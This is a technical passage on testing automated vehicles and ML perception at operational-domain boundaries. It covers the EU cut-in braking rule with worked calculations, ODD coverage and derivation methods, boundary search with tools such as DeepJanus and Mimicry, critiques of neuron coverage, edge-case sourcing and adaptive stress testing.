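Inside the ODD, the requirements define the expected response. York University identifies working out the correct response outside the ODD as the main difficulty. This is easy for the helicopter estimator, which must output "validity=True" when all its inputs are in range and "validity=False" otherwise. Its developers may also narrow a range where data is thin or the model performs badly, so the tester should use both the original and the narrowed limits. For a vehicle, the correct response outside the ODD is a manoeuvre, and the tester has to specify how soon it should start and where it should end.

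Each test needs several runs, because the light, the tyres and the timing of the other vehicles differ slightly each time. If the shuttle fails one run in ten at some setting, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating all 37 tests 29 times would require 1,073 runs, or about 180 hours of track time at ten minutes each, and would probably still miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

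Most testers will have to limit the number of tests they run. Hiroshima University describes work that treats test selection as an optimisation problem, choosing the points near a boundary that give the best chance of finding a defect within a fixed number of tests. In the EU, the manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the approval authority then decides which combinations of test parameters to use and records them so that others can repeat the test.

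### The EU rule for vehicles that cut in

The procedure also works for a required-performance limit, and the EU has published one with numbers. Suppose a car moves into the shuttle's lane with little room to spare. Whether the shuttle must avoid hitting it depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The European Commission measures it at the moment the car is more than 30 cm into the lane, and requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if

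time to collision ≥ v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force.

The formula adds up the distance the vehicle needs. The gap closes by vρ before the brakes act. While the braking force builds up over τ, the loss is about the same as from a delay of half that time, or vτ/2. At full force, it takes a further v²/(2β) to bring the closing speed to zero. Dividing the total by v turns the distance into a time. (Treating the build-up as a delay overstates the distance by about 2 cm in the case below.)

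For a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted, the Commission assumes braking of β = 6 m/s², with ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. At 60 km/h (16.67 m/s), the limit is 16.67/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 s, or a gap of 27.3 metres. If anyone is standing or unbelted, the Commission assumes the vehicle brakes more gently, at 2.4 m/s², when a car cuts in.

| Closing speed | Limit, everyone belted | Limit, someone standing or unbelted |
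|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

A shuttle that allows standing passengers has two braking limits to test, one for cars and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttle has to brake harder for a pedestrian or cyclist than for a car, because the Commission assumes braking at 6 m/s² in those cases even when passengers are standing.

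Calculation can reveal some failures. In an earlier example, the shuttle took half a second to react and braked at 5 m/s². At a closing speed of 60 km/h it needs 2.17 s, so with belted passengers it breaks the rule. Even if it noticed the car early and was already braking fully when the car cut in, it would need 1.67 s. It would then meet the rule only at closing speeds up to 54 km/h, so it would pass a test at 50 km/h. Because the shuttle can't exceed 60 km/h, a closing speed of 60 km/h arises only when the other vehicle is hardly moving forward, as when a car pulls out of a parking space.

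Suppose the manufacturer fixes this and brings the shuttle to a track. The instruments there measure the gap to within 0.2 metres, the closing speed to within 0.5 km/h and the moment of the cut-in to within 0.02 s. At 60 km/h, these errors could together shift a test by about 0.06 s relative to the limit. An error in speed changes both the time to collision and the limit. If the measured time to collision is between 1.58 and 1.70 s, nobody can be certain that the rule required the shuttle to avoid the collision.

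| Time to collision | Gap | Is a collision a failure? | Impact speed if the shuttle brakes as the formula assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 s | 50.0 m | Yes | No collision |
| 1.70 s | 28.3 m | Yes | No collision |
| 1.64 s | 27.3 m | Too close to call | About zero |
| 1.58 s | 26.3 m | No | 12 km/h |
| 1.30 s | 21.7 m | No | 30 km/h |
| 1.00 s | 16.7 m | No | 41 km/h |

The Commission requires tests with cut-ins where the vehicle can avoid a collision and cut-ins where it can't. For the second kind, it writes that below the limit "it can no longer be assumed that there will be no collision avoidance", which is almost certainly a slip for the opposite. The vehicle may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes the occupants and other road users safer.

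The rule sets no maximum impact speed for these cases, but it requires the vehicle to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction. Testers can compare their results with the last column of the table. A shuttle that stops in time at 1.70 s but hits the car at 55 km/h at 1.58 s shows the same kind of jump as Uber's test car, which braked only gently once it could no longer avoid a collision.

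The rule also applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in. A shuttle could pass every test with a clear view and still fail when a car emerges from behind a parked lorry 0.8 s before cutting in. The requirement holds in all weather, so the tester should repeat the 1.70 s run in 2.5 mm of rain, when the tyres may not grip well enough to brake at 6 m/s².

### Leaving the ODD

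At a declared limit, the vehicle should switch from driving to reaching a minimal risk condition. The European Commission also requires it to anticipate leaving its operational design domain. While stopping, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and to halt in the safest possible place.

From 60 km/h, that braking takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres. A shuttle that starts braking at the edge of its permitted area will stop about 35 metres outside it, so it has to start earlier. Rain can exceed the limit with less warning, within seconds in a cloudburst, so the most a tester can demand is that the shuttle starts braking promptly.

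A single test on each side of the limit would miss most of the ways this can go wrong. For rain, a fuller set could look like this:

| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The shuttle is parked and it is raining at 3.5 mm an hour | It doesn't set off |
| Rain holds steady at 1.9 mm | It keeps driving |
| Rain jumps from 1 to 10 mm | It starts to stop at once |
| Rain wavers between 2 and 3 mm for ten minutes | If it stops, it doesn't keep restarting |
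| Rain passes 3 mm while the shuttle is on a level crossing | It clears the tracks before stopping |
| Rain drops to 1 mm after the stop | It resumes only after confirming that the cause has gone |

The test at 1.9 mm matters because a shuttle could pass all the others by stopping at the first drop of rain. The Commission wants tests to confirm that a vehicle doesn't block the lane by stopping too often.

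Testers may simulate conditions at the limits of the operating range, for example by feeding a shuttle a false rain reading. This checks how the shuttle responds, but not whether it can recognise heavy rain, because testing recognition requires real water.

False readings also occur in service. A car parking itself in a garage may briefly calculate that it is on the street outside. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for self-parking cars, a car that only appears to leave its operational design domain (ODD) may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. The rules give temporary inaccuracy in the car's position as an example of a cause.

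The rule sets no limit on how long the confirmation may take. At the maximum of 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres during a three-second check, which could put it well into the street if the reading was right. The tester should ask the manufacturer to declare a maximum time and distance, then run two tests with the same position signal, one where the car is actually inside and should carry on, and one where it is leaving and should stop. The 2022 rules, which apply to the shuttle, contain no allowance for confirmation.

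### Measuring how much of the ODD the tests cover

Testers can look for parts of the ODD they have missed by dividing it into cells and counting the cells that contain at least one test. EASA expects developers to show that their test data covers the whole ODD but doesn't prescribe a method. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose one in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and try it on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

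VerticalCAS has five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into intervals gives about 55 million cells. The researchers reduced the number to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and treating the other aircraft's climb rate as fixed, since it flew level in all their scenarios.

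They then removed encounters that could not physically end in a near collision, which means a height difference of 100 feet or less. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 530 feet in 10 seconds. With 10 seconds left, height differences above about 630 feet therefore don't need testing. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

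| | Before removing harmless encounters | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with at least one test | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

The tests came from earlier experiments that were not designed for coverage, so low coverage was likely. They contained 1.97 million recorded states, which shows how easily a huge data set can repeat the same few conditions. The researchers then removed more than two-thirds of the cells that the tests had reached. The most useful result is the list of the 74,415 missing cells, which a tester can turn into new scenarios.

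Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this holds only in their scenarios. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend, the gap can close twice as fast. The previous advice affects whether the system switches unstably between "climb" and "descend", which boundary tests should look for. Even encounters with aircraft moving apart are harmless only if the system doesn't wrongly tell a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. The same data covers at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million cells.

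When the operating range is divided into cells, covering a cell shows only that someone tested there, not that the system behaved correctly. Coverage also can't replace boundary tests, because a run at 52 km/h covers the cell from 50 to 60 km/h without testing the system at either 50 or 60.

### Deriving an ODD from data

Some systems operate in conditions too complicated for experts to describe with a list of limits. For these systems, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the operational design domain (ODD) from records of past operation. Their method centres a bell-shaped curve on each recorded point. Combining the curves gives every possible condition a score between 0 and 1, and conditions above a threshold count as inside the ODD. To set the threshold, they hold back some of the records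 and choose a value that wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of them, such as 10%. If engineers know that certain conditions are off limits, the method shrinks the nearby curves until those conditions score close to zero.

The obvious alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, but it can include large regions with no recorded data. In a test with one region removed from the VerticalCAS data, the convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points from that region, and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when it was given the conditions to exclude.

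The derived ODD is conservative. More than 99% of the points it accepted belonged to the system's known ODD, but at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the test points that belonged there. For the system's horizontal counterpart, the figure was 46%. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known ODD, so the method left those parts out. A monitor using this ODD would raise many false alarms in conditions the designers meant to allow.

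A tester can still find the boundary by starting at a recorded point and moving outwards until the score drops below the threshold, then testing on each side. But the boundary does not necessarily separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD includes unsafe conditions if they are in the records. For example, if the shuttle had often driven too fast in fog without hitting anyone, the method would include fast driving in fog.

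### A parameter nobody declared

Every step so far depends on the list of parameters. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians when a low sun shines into the camera. The ODD sets limits on the amount of light but not its direction. A crew runs all 37 tests 29 times each around midday in June, and the shuttle passes all 1,073 runs. On an October morning it drives east into the low sun at 10,000 lux, well within its declared range, and fails to detect a woman on a crossing.

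More runs at the same points wouldn't have helped, and neither would a coverage count, since every cell on the list could contain a test. The crew could also have followed the EU's list of conditions and still missed the problem, because the list includes time of day and light intensity but not the position of the sun. Elsewhere in the same regulation, the European Commission gives low sunlight glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the wider problem, that the limits engineers set for a whole system don't always match the limits in the data that affect the model. This detector's performance depends on how much of the image is washed out, which a light meter on the roof doesn't measure.

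To find missing parameters, Ciuffo and colleagues recommend comparing the parameter list with sources outside the test programme, such as accident data and recorded drives. If an accident report gives low sun as a cause and the test database has no field for it, the sun's height should be added to the list.

Repeat runs can also reveal that a parameter is missing from the declared list, if the crew lets undeclared conditions vary. If the shuttle passes at noon and fails at eight in the morning with the same declared settings, an undeclared condition has changed. Spreading the 29 runs over different hours, directions and seasons is therefore better than doing them all in one afternoon, provided the crew records the time, place and heading of each run. From those records, the tester can work out the sun's position in all 1,073 runs and will find that it was high every time. The sun's height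 then becomes a seventh parameter for the shuttle, which the crew has tested only at the high end.

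## Locating the points where a trained model's behaviour changes

The shuttle's detector found pedestrians when the sun was high but missed a woman on a crossing when the sun was low. Its behaviour boundary is at some sun height in between, well inside the declared range of light. Training ignores the limits in the operational design domain (ODD), so a model's output can change in the middle of a permitted range, wherever training examples were few or the model relied on a misleading cue.

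Boundary-value analysis doesn't help much here because it needs a next value to test, such as 61 km/h after 60. A million-pixel colour image has about six million "next" images, one for each value moved up or down by a single step, and nearly all of them look identical to the original. If a tester keeps taking such steps at random, the image turns into noise long before it shows a different pedestrian. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that meaningful images are a tiny portion of all possible pixel combinations.

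So the tester has to change something other than pixels, such as a physical condition in a simulator (the sun's height, for example) or a compact description from which software redraws the image.

### Bisecting the sun's height

Suppose a simulator reproduces the October failure with the sun 8° above the horizon, but the detector finds the same woman with the sun at 40°. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still give different results, and repeats.

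| Test | Sun's height | Result | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8° and 40° | Missed at 8°, found at 40° | 8° and 40° |
| 1 | 24° | Found | 8° and 24° |
| 2 | 16° | Found | 8° and 16° |
| 3 | 12° | Missed | 12° and 16° |
| 4 | 14° | Missed | 14° and 16° |
| 5 | 15° | Found | 14° and 15° |

Five tests locate the behaviour boundary to within a degree, whereas testing every whole degree in between would take 31 tests. Everything else in the scene must stay fixed, including the woman's coat and her distance from the shuttle, so the result applies only to that scene.

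### Noisy results and hidden bands

Bisection never rechecks a result, so a single misleading run can put the boundary in the wrong place. For example, small differences in the woman's stride might make the detector miss her one time in five at 16°. If the only run at 16° is a miss, the search discards every height below it. The detector then detects her at 20°, 18° and 17°, and the search places the boundary between 16° and 17°. A run of identical results after one different result is a warning sign of this error. Running each height five times and taking the majority result reduces the chance of an error at 16° from 20% to about 6%, but repeats help less at 14° or 15°, where the detector misses her close to half the time.

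Repeated tests of the same scene can give different results even in a simulator. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scene five times with the same traffic settings in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and got two different outcomes.

They treat each run as a random draw and fit a curve to the results. For the shuttle, the curve would be

P(found) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x₀)))

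where x is the sun's height, x₀ is the height at which the detector finds the woman half the time, and β sets how steep the change is. If x₀ is 14.5° and the detector finds her 80% of the time at 16°, β is about 0.92 per degree, and the curve gives these chances of a miss:

| Sun's height | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|
| 14.5° | 1 in 2 |
| 16° | 1 in 5 |
| 19.5° | 1 in 100 |
| 31.5° | 1.5 in 10 million |

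The last figure is what the shuttle's failure budget allowed for pedestrians. A safe lower limit for the sun's elevation would therefore be 17° above the point the search locates, but only if the curve keeps its shape that far out, which a few dozen runs can't confirm. The halfway point is useful for comparing systems but not for setting a limit.

Bulat and colleagues compared seven driving programs this way. In one scene, the gap between two parked cars shrinks from 3.64 metres to zero over twelve widths, with three runs at each. They fitted one curve for the probability that a program attempts the gap and another for the probability that it gets through without contact. For TFv6, these curves cross 50% at 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it stops attempting the gap at about the same width where it stops fitting through cleanly. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempted the gap at every width, even when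 it was fully closed. Their attempt curves are flat and therefore have no boundary to locate, which is a much worse result than a misplaced boundary.

The usual CARLA score would have hidden this, because it rewards progress along the route and deducts for collisions. On the widths too narrow to pass, SimLingo averaged 52.2 by pushing through, while the programs that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

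Bisection can also miss failures because it finds only one boundary. Suppose a wet road reflects sunlight into the shuttle's camera when the sun is between 30° and 33° high, and the detector fails there too. The search above never tests those heights, because the detector found the woman at 24° and the search moved lower. A safer procedure starts with a coarse sweep, say every 2°, and bisects between any neighbouring heights that gave different results. The sweep can still miss a failing band narrower than its spacing.

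The order of results can be the reverse of what a tester expects. In a scene with a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside, Bulat and colleagues found that TFv6 would not pass in 20 of 36 runs, starting with the variants where nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly every time only when the obstacles stuck out furthest. A boundary also does not carry over from one scene to the next. SimLingo needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars but only 2.44 metres between a vending machine and street barriers.

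### Searching several conditions at once

With three parameters, the boundary is a surface, and a grid fine enough to trace it requires many simulations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, studied a car cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second. They varied the initial distance between the vehicles, the speed of the car cutting in and the duration of its lane change, and first ran a full grid of 27,000 simulations to locate the hazardous cases.

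One method divides the search space into regions and looks for those containing both safe and hazardous results, since a boundary must run through them. It gives these regions extra priority, especially when the safe and hazardous results nearest the threshold are still far from it. Early in the search, it ignores this extra priority at random so that it doesn't settle on the first boundary it finds. It stops once its samples cover 80% of the space and a model trained on some of the results predicts the rest well enough.

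The method stopped after 2,750 runs, about a tenth of the grid. Wu and colleagues score it by averaging the share of the true hazardous region that it found and the share of the region it identified that was truly hazardous. It scored 0.911, against 0.876 without the bonus for boundary regions.

All the hazardous cases formed one region. In the two cases furthest apart, the vehicle had the same flaw. It kept its speed until the other car had almost finished changing lanes. Wu and colleagues conclude that an engineer needs to analyse only one case per region. Two cases from one simulated system are weak evidence for that conclusion, and neighbouring failures from two separate flaws would merge into a single region.

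*ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, uses a simpler rule. It splits each parameter's range into ten bins, marks the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and runs 10,000 more tests where the marked ranges overlap. The rule can miss a boundary that depends on a combination of parameters. If the shuttle's detector failed only in the top fifth of the rain range and the bottom fifth of the light range, even the wettest bins would average 80% success, and the rule would mark none of them.

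### When a boundary is a fault

Any system that can give two answers has a boundary between them, so whether a boundary indicates a fault depends on what the system is required to do. In the earlier cut-in example, the shuttle's behaviour boundary was at 2.17 seconds and the EU rule's limit was at 1.64, so the fault was the 0.53-second range between them. If the manufacturer lowers the boundary to 1.5 seconds, a search will still find collisions at 1.4, but the shuttle will no longer be breaking the rule.

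*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the search. It trains a simulated car to cause collisions while keeping it out of situations where no braking or swerving could have helped, so the remaining collisions are avoidable in principle. The scenarios made three simple driving controllers crash 89% of the time. Retraining one of the controllers on such scenarios lowered its collision rate on new routes from 85% to 7%, which is good evidence that most of those crashes were avoidable. The 89% is a poor guide to how often a capable system would crash, though. CARLA's built-in autopilot crashed in 11 of 100 left-turn scenarios generated against it.

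The line between avoidable and unavoidable collisions is partly a choice. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) classes a cut-in as infeasible if it requires braking harder than 7.06 m/s², while the EU rule assumes 6 m/s² with belted passengers. A collision in a cut-in that requires braking at 6.5 m/s² would therefore count as a failure under the paper's limit but not under the EU rule.

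For images no such formula exists, and someone has to judge whether the model should have given a different answer.

### DeepJanus and the frontier of behaviours

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. They call the set of such pairs the frontier. They tried the tool on a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated car that steers by camera.

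DeepJanus never edits pixels. It describes a digit by the control points of the curves that form it, and a road by points along its centre line, so a small change gives another plausible digit or road. The search then works like this:

1. Take an input that the system handles correctly, copy it, and shift a control point in one copy. The two copies form a pair.
2. Measure the system's margin on each. For a digit, this is the confidence in the right answer minus the highest confidence in any other. For the car, it is how far the car stays inside its lane.
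3. Multiply the two margins. A negative product means that one member succeeds and the other fails, so the pair is on the frontier.
4. Score the pair for being close together and for being far from the pairs already stored.
5. Keep the best pairs, change them at random, and repeat. This is an evolutionary search, and for digits it ran for 4,000 rounds with 100 pairs.

For example, a classifier might give a handwritten 5 a confidence of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6", a margin of 0.15. After a small shift in one curve, the confidences might be 0.45 and 0.50, a margin of −0.05. The product of the two margins is negative, so the pair of images is on the frontier.

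Riccio and Tonella propose that a good system should start to fail only on inputs nobody could reasonably expect it to handle. They trained a good and a poor version of each system and checked the inputs on which each one failed. For digits, a person had to recognise the original number. For roads, the tightest bend had to meet the US design guideline, which sets a minimum radius of 47 feet at 15 mph.

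| System | Failing inputs checked | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 |
| Digits, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 |
| Car trained on 30 varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Car trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 |

The well-trained car left its lane on only one road that met the guideline, and that road exceeded the guideline's minimum by less than half a foot. The digit results are weaker than the car results. A classifier with 99% accuracy failed on 69 images that a person could read, but only one person judged each image, and the average confidence in those 69 answers was barely above "borderline".

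The frontier's size distinguishes good models from poor ones less well than its contents do. Riccio and Tonella measured the average distance of the failing digits from a standard printed digit. It was less than 3% larger for the good classifier than for the poor one, even though the poor one makes about 18 times as many errors. For the failing roads, the difference between the two cars wasn't statistically significant.

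### Small perturbations are a different test

Attackers can also change a model's answer by adding noise too faint for people to notice, which produces an adversarial example. The picture looks the same as before, so its correct label is hardly ever in doubt and the oracle problem mostly disappears. But such noise rarely occurs on a street unless someone puts it there or the camera is faulty, so adversarial examples mainly test security.

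A frontier search changes what the picture shows, so the tester must check whether the right answer has changed too, but the inputs are closer to what the system could meet in service. Riccio and Tonella ran both a frontier search and DLFuzz, a tool that perturbs pixels, on the digit classifiers. DLFuzz found failures at about the same distance for the good classifier as for the poor one, so its results could not be used to tell them apart.

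### Mimicry and blended images

Street photographs have no set of control points. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses an image generator instead. The generator is a neural network trained on the same kind of images as the classifier, and it turns layers of numbers into a picture. The early layers control shape, and the last ones mostly control colour.

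Mimicry first generates an image of one class, say a 5, and checks that the classifier gets it right. It looks up the classifier's second most likely answer, say 6, and generates a 6. Then it blends the two layer by layer:

blend = κ × (numbers for the 5) + (1 − κ) × (numbers for the 6)

An evolutionary search adjusts κ for each layer to reduce |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's confidences in the two classes. This measure is zero when the confidences are equal. The search can use up to 15,000 classifications per image. Targeting the class with the second-highest confidence saves effort, because an image of a 5, for example, usually needs less change to become a 6 than to become a 1.

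Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and with Sinvad, which adds random noise to a generator's numbers. They used five sets of images and asked about 20 people per set to tick every class they could recognise. An image is valid if a person saw any class from the set in it, and it keeps its label if the person saw the original class. Each cell in the table gives the share of valid images, then the share that kept their label.

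| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97%, 46% | 79%, 36% | 83%, 69% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 94%, 42% | 76%, 27% | 82%, 27% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87%, 24% | 67%, 13% | 79%, 33% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80%, 47% | 59%, 26% | Can't run |
| Ten animal classes (ImageNet) | 71%, 19% | 71%, 24% | Can't run |

Mimicry's images are the most often valid, but the second figure matters more to a tester, because a classifier that answers "6" may be right if people no longer see a 5. For handwritten digits, people saw the original class in 46% of cases and the intended rival in 42%, so these images are about as ambiguous to people as to the classifier. For animals, only 25% of responses named either of the two classes, and most of the "valid" images looked like some third animal. The figures come from only ten images per method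 in each set.

"Valid" has a looser meaning here than in the DeepJanus study, which counted a digit as valid only if a person recognised the original number. The label figures in this table are the ones to compare with the 2020 result of 69 out of 90.

Equal confidence may be the wrong target for the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes whenever the detector's confidence in "pedestrian" exceeds 0.2, its behaviour changes there, and an image at 0.5 is well within the braking range. The search should target the threshold the vehicle uses. Blending is also unlikely to produce the person carrying a mirror, because a generator has little basis for drawing what its training images lacked.

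*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) replaces the evolutionary search with bisection on the blending weight. It also pulls images towards the generator's average, which makes them more typical and less varied. On handwritten digits, the plain version needed 504 starting images to produce 11 failures that people accepted as valid. Adapting the strength of the pull to each image produced 15 such failures from 161 starting images. The adaptive version brought almost no gain on small photographs, where a strong fixed pull did far better.

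### Filtering out invalid images

Having people check every image is slow, so testers want software to discard the invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the system's domain. The validators passed 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

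Misjudging more than one image in five is a high error rate for a safety test, and the errors can remove valid test cases. Both validators use a network trained to compress and redraw the training images, and they reject any image that the network redraws badly. This filters out static and smears, but also anything unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators had trouble with simple images that looked different from the original set but were still clear to people. An image of a pedestrian carrying a mattress could be rejected for the same reason. It is therefore worth looking briefly at rejected images before deleting them.

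### Neuron coverage

Some researchers use a model's internal activity to judge whether it has been tested enough. A neural network consists of computing units called neurons, which each output a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers count the lines of code their tests run.

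*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced neuron boundary coverage, which is based on the lowest and highest output of each neuron over the training data. The score is the percentage of the regions beyond those extremes that the tests reach. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2,000 such regions, one below and one above each neuron's range, so a test set that reaches 300 of them scores 15%. Reaching one of these regions doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, which can also change while every neuron stays within its range.

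Ma and colleagues found that ordinary test images seldom reach the outer regions and that adversarial examples raise coverage. They concluded that higher coverage may improve the chance of finding defects. But adversarial examples are both unusual and chosen to cause errors, so the experiment can't show which property raised coverage. Coloured static would probably also push many neurons out of range, but it wouldn't test whether the shuttle detects pedestrians. Riccio and Tonella cite earlier work in which invalid inputs from test generators influenced neuron coverage.

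Later evidence on coverage is mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient, though the paper also promotes a rival method.

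Coverage remains easy to measure. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six versions of it. A tester who sees a low score can check whether a large test set keeps repeating the same few conditions. But a high score doesn't justify ending the tests, and an assessor shouldn't accept it as evidence that the shuttle detects pedestrians more reliably.

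## Finding edge cases and dealing with them

A search for behaviour boundaries starts from a scene already in a simulator, so it won't produce a person carrying a mirror unless a tester thinks of mirrors. Testers therefore collect edge cases from several sources, each with its own gaps, and then decide how much each case matters and what to do about it. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that this can be hard even when the case is well known.

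### Where edge cases come from

Hazard analysis needs no data. Engineers list what the shuttle does, such as yielding to a stopped school bus, and ask what would happen if it did each thing too early, too late, too briefly or not at all. A shuttle that yields too briefly might stop for the bus and then drive on while children are still crossing, and the team can write that case down before any vehicle has done it. The method is limited by what the engineers can imagine, and it works better for the vehicle's actions than for its perception.

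Operating records contain edge cases that nobody imagined. Koopman, Kane and Black's *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* suggests that developers monitor the fleet aggressively for near misses and fix each cause before a similar case hurts someone. The paper also warns that edge cases can arrive together. If unusual costumes confuse the detector, every shuttle in a fleet of 500 will meet them on Halloween evening, before anyone can prepare a fix. Useful records are also rare. The robotaxi company Motional says that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew, and it built a machine-learning system called Omnitag to search for the useful part.

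A vehicle's own logs can also leave out its worst mistakes. If a shuttle never detects a pedestrian and misses her by half a metre, its logs show an uneventful trip, whereas braking hard for her at the last moment would have been logged as a hard stop. Observations from outside the vehicle can reveal some of these mistakes. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that school bus drivers in Austin, Texas, hadn't told the district about robotaxis illegally passing their buses. The district discovered the violations when it reviewed video from cameras on the buses.

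Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring whether a new image is more than a set distance from the training images, for example by comparing the model's internal representations of them. This could catch a costume that nobody has seen before. It is less effective on new combinations of familiar objects, and it can miss images that the model represents poorly. If the model represents a person lying in the road much as it represents a bin bag, the software won't flag the image.

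Another approach is to run two models on the same recording and keep the moments when they disagree. If the lidar model finds a pedestrian and the camera model doesn't, one of them is wrong, and a person has to review only those few seconds. The approach misses any error that both models make. Suppose each model misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. If half of the misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the same training data, both models miss one pedestrian in 20,000.

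Testers can also combine ordinary conditions systematically. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest testing essentially all of these combinations, or corner cases, to expose the few that cause special problems. But this method covers only the conditions testers have listed, and some troublesome conditions look unremarkable to people. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of a light haze that makes perception fail. A tester who lists "fog" could easily overlook haze.

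Scenario generators create test cases automatically. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from recorded failures. This keeps the scenarios realistic, but the records include only failures that someone noticed.

Other generators search a simulator for failures, but the failures they find often don't occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many easy-to-run tests on a stand-in, such as a simulator, with a few on the target system. It learns how far the stand-in's results differ from the target's and uses the corrected predictions to choose the next target tests, favouring realistic scenarios and a variety of failures. On driving, object-handling and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random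 sampling and competing methods.

### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation of a mature system wastes nearly all its runs, because nearly nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing gives control of the system's surroundings to an algorithm that learns to cause failures, and in particular likely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a version that works even when the tester can't see inside the system. For the shuttle, it would go like this:

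1. The tester fixes a starting situation, such as a pedestrian on the pavement 40 metres ahead of the shuttle.
2. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, which is anything random in the surroundings, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace. A statistical model gives the probability p of each choice.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, and the shuttle responds.
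4. The algorithm receives log p as its reward for that step. This is close to zero for an ordinary disturbance and strongly negative for a freakish one.
5. The run ends at a collision or a time limit. A collision earns a fixed reward, which can be zero. Without one, the algorithm loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure.
6. The algorithm uses the total to choose better disturbances and starts again.

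Suppose an ordinary step has a probability of 0.9, a sudden change of pace 0.05, and a leap into the road one in a million. The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions taken. A collision adds zero to this total, and a miss subtracts one point per centimetre. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the highest score is the most likely one found.

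| Run | What the pedestrian does | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten ordinary steps | Misses by 300 cm | −301.1 |
| B | Nine ordinary steps and one change of pace | Misses by 40 cm | −43.9 |
| C | Nine ordinary steps and a leap | Collision | −14.8 |
| D | Eight ordinary steps and two changes of pace | Collision | −6.8 |

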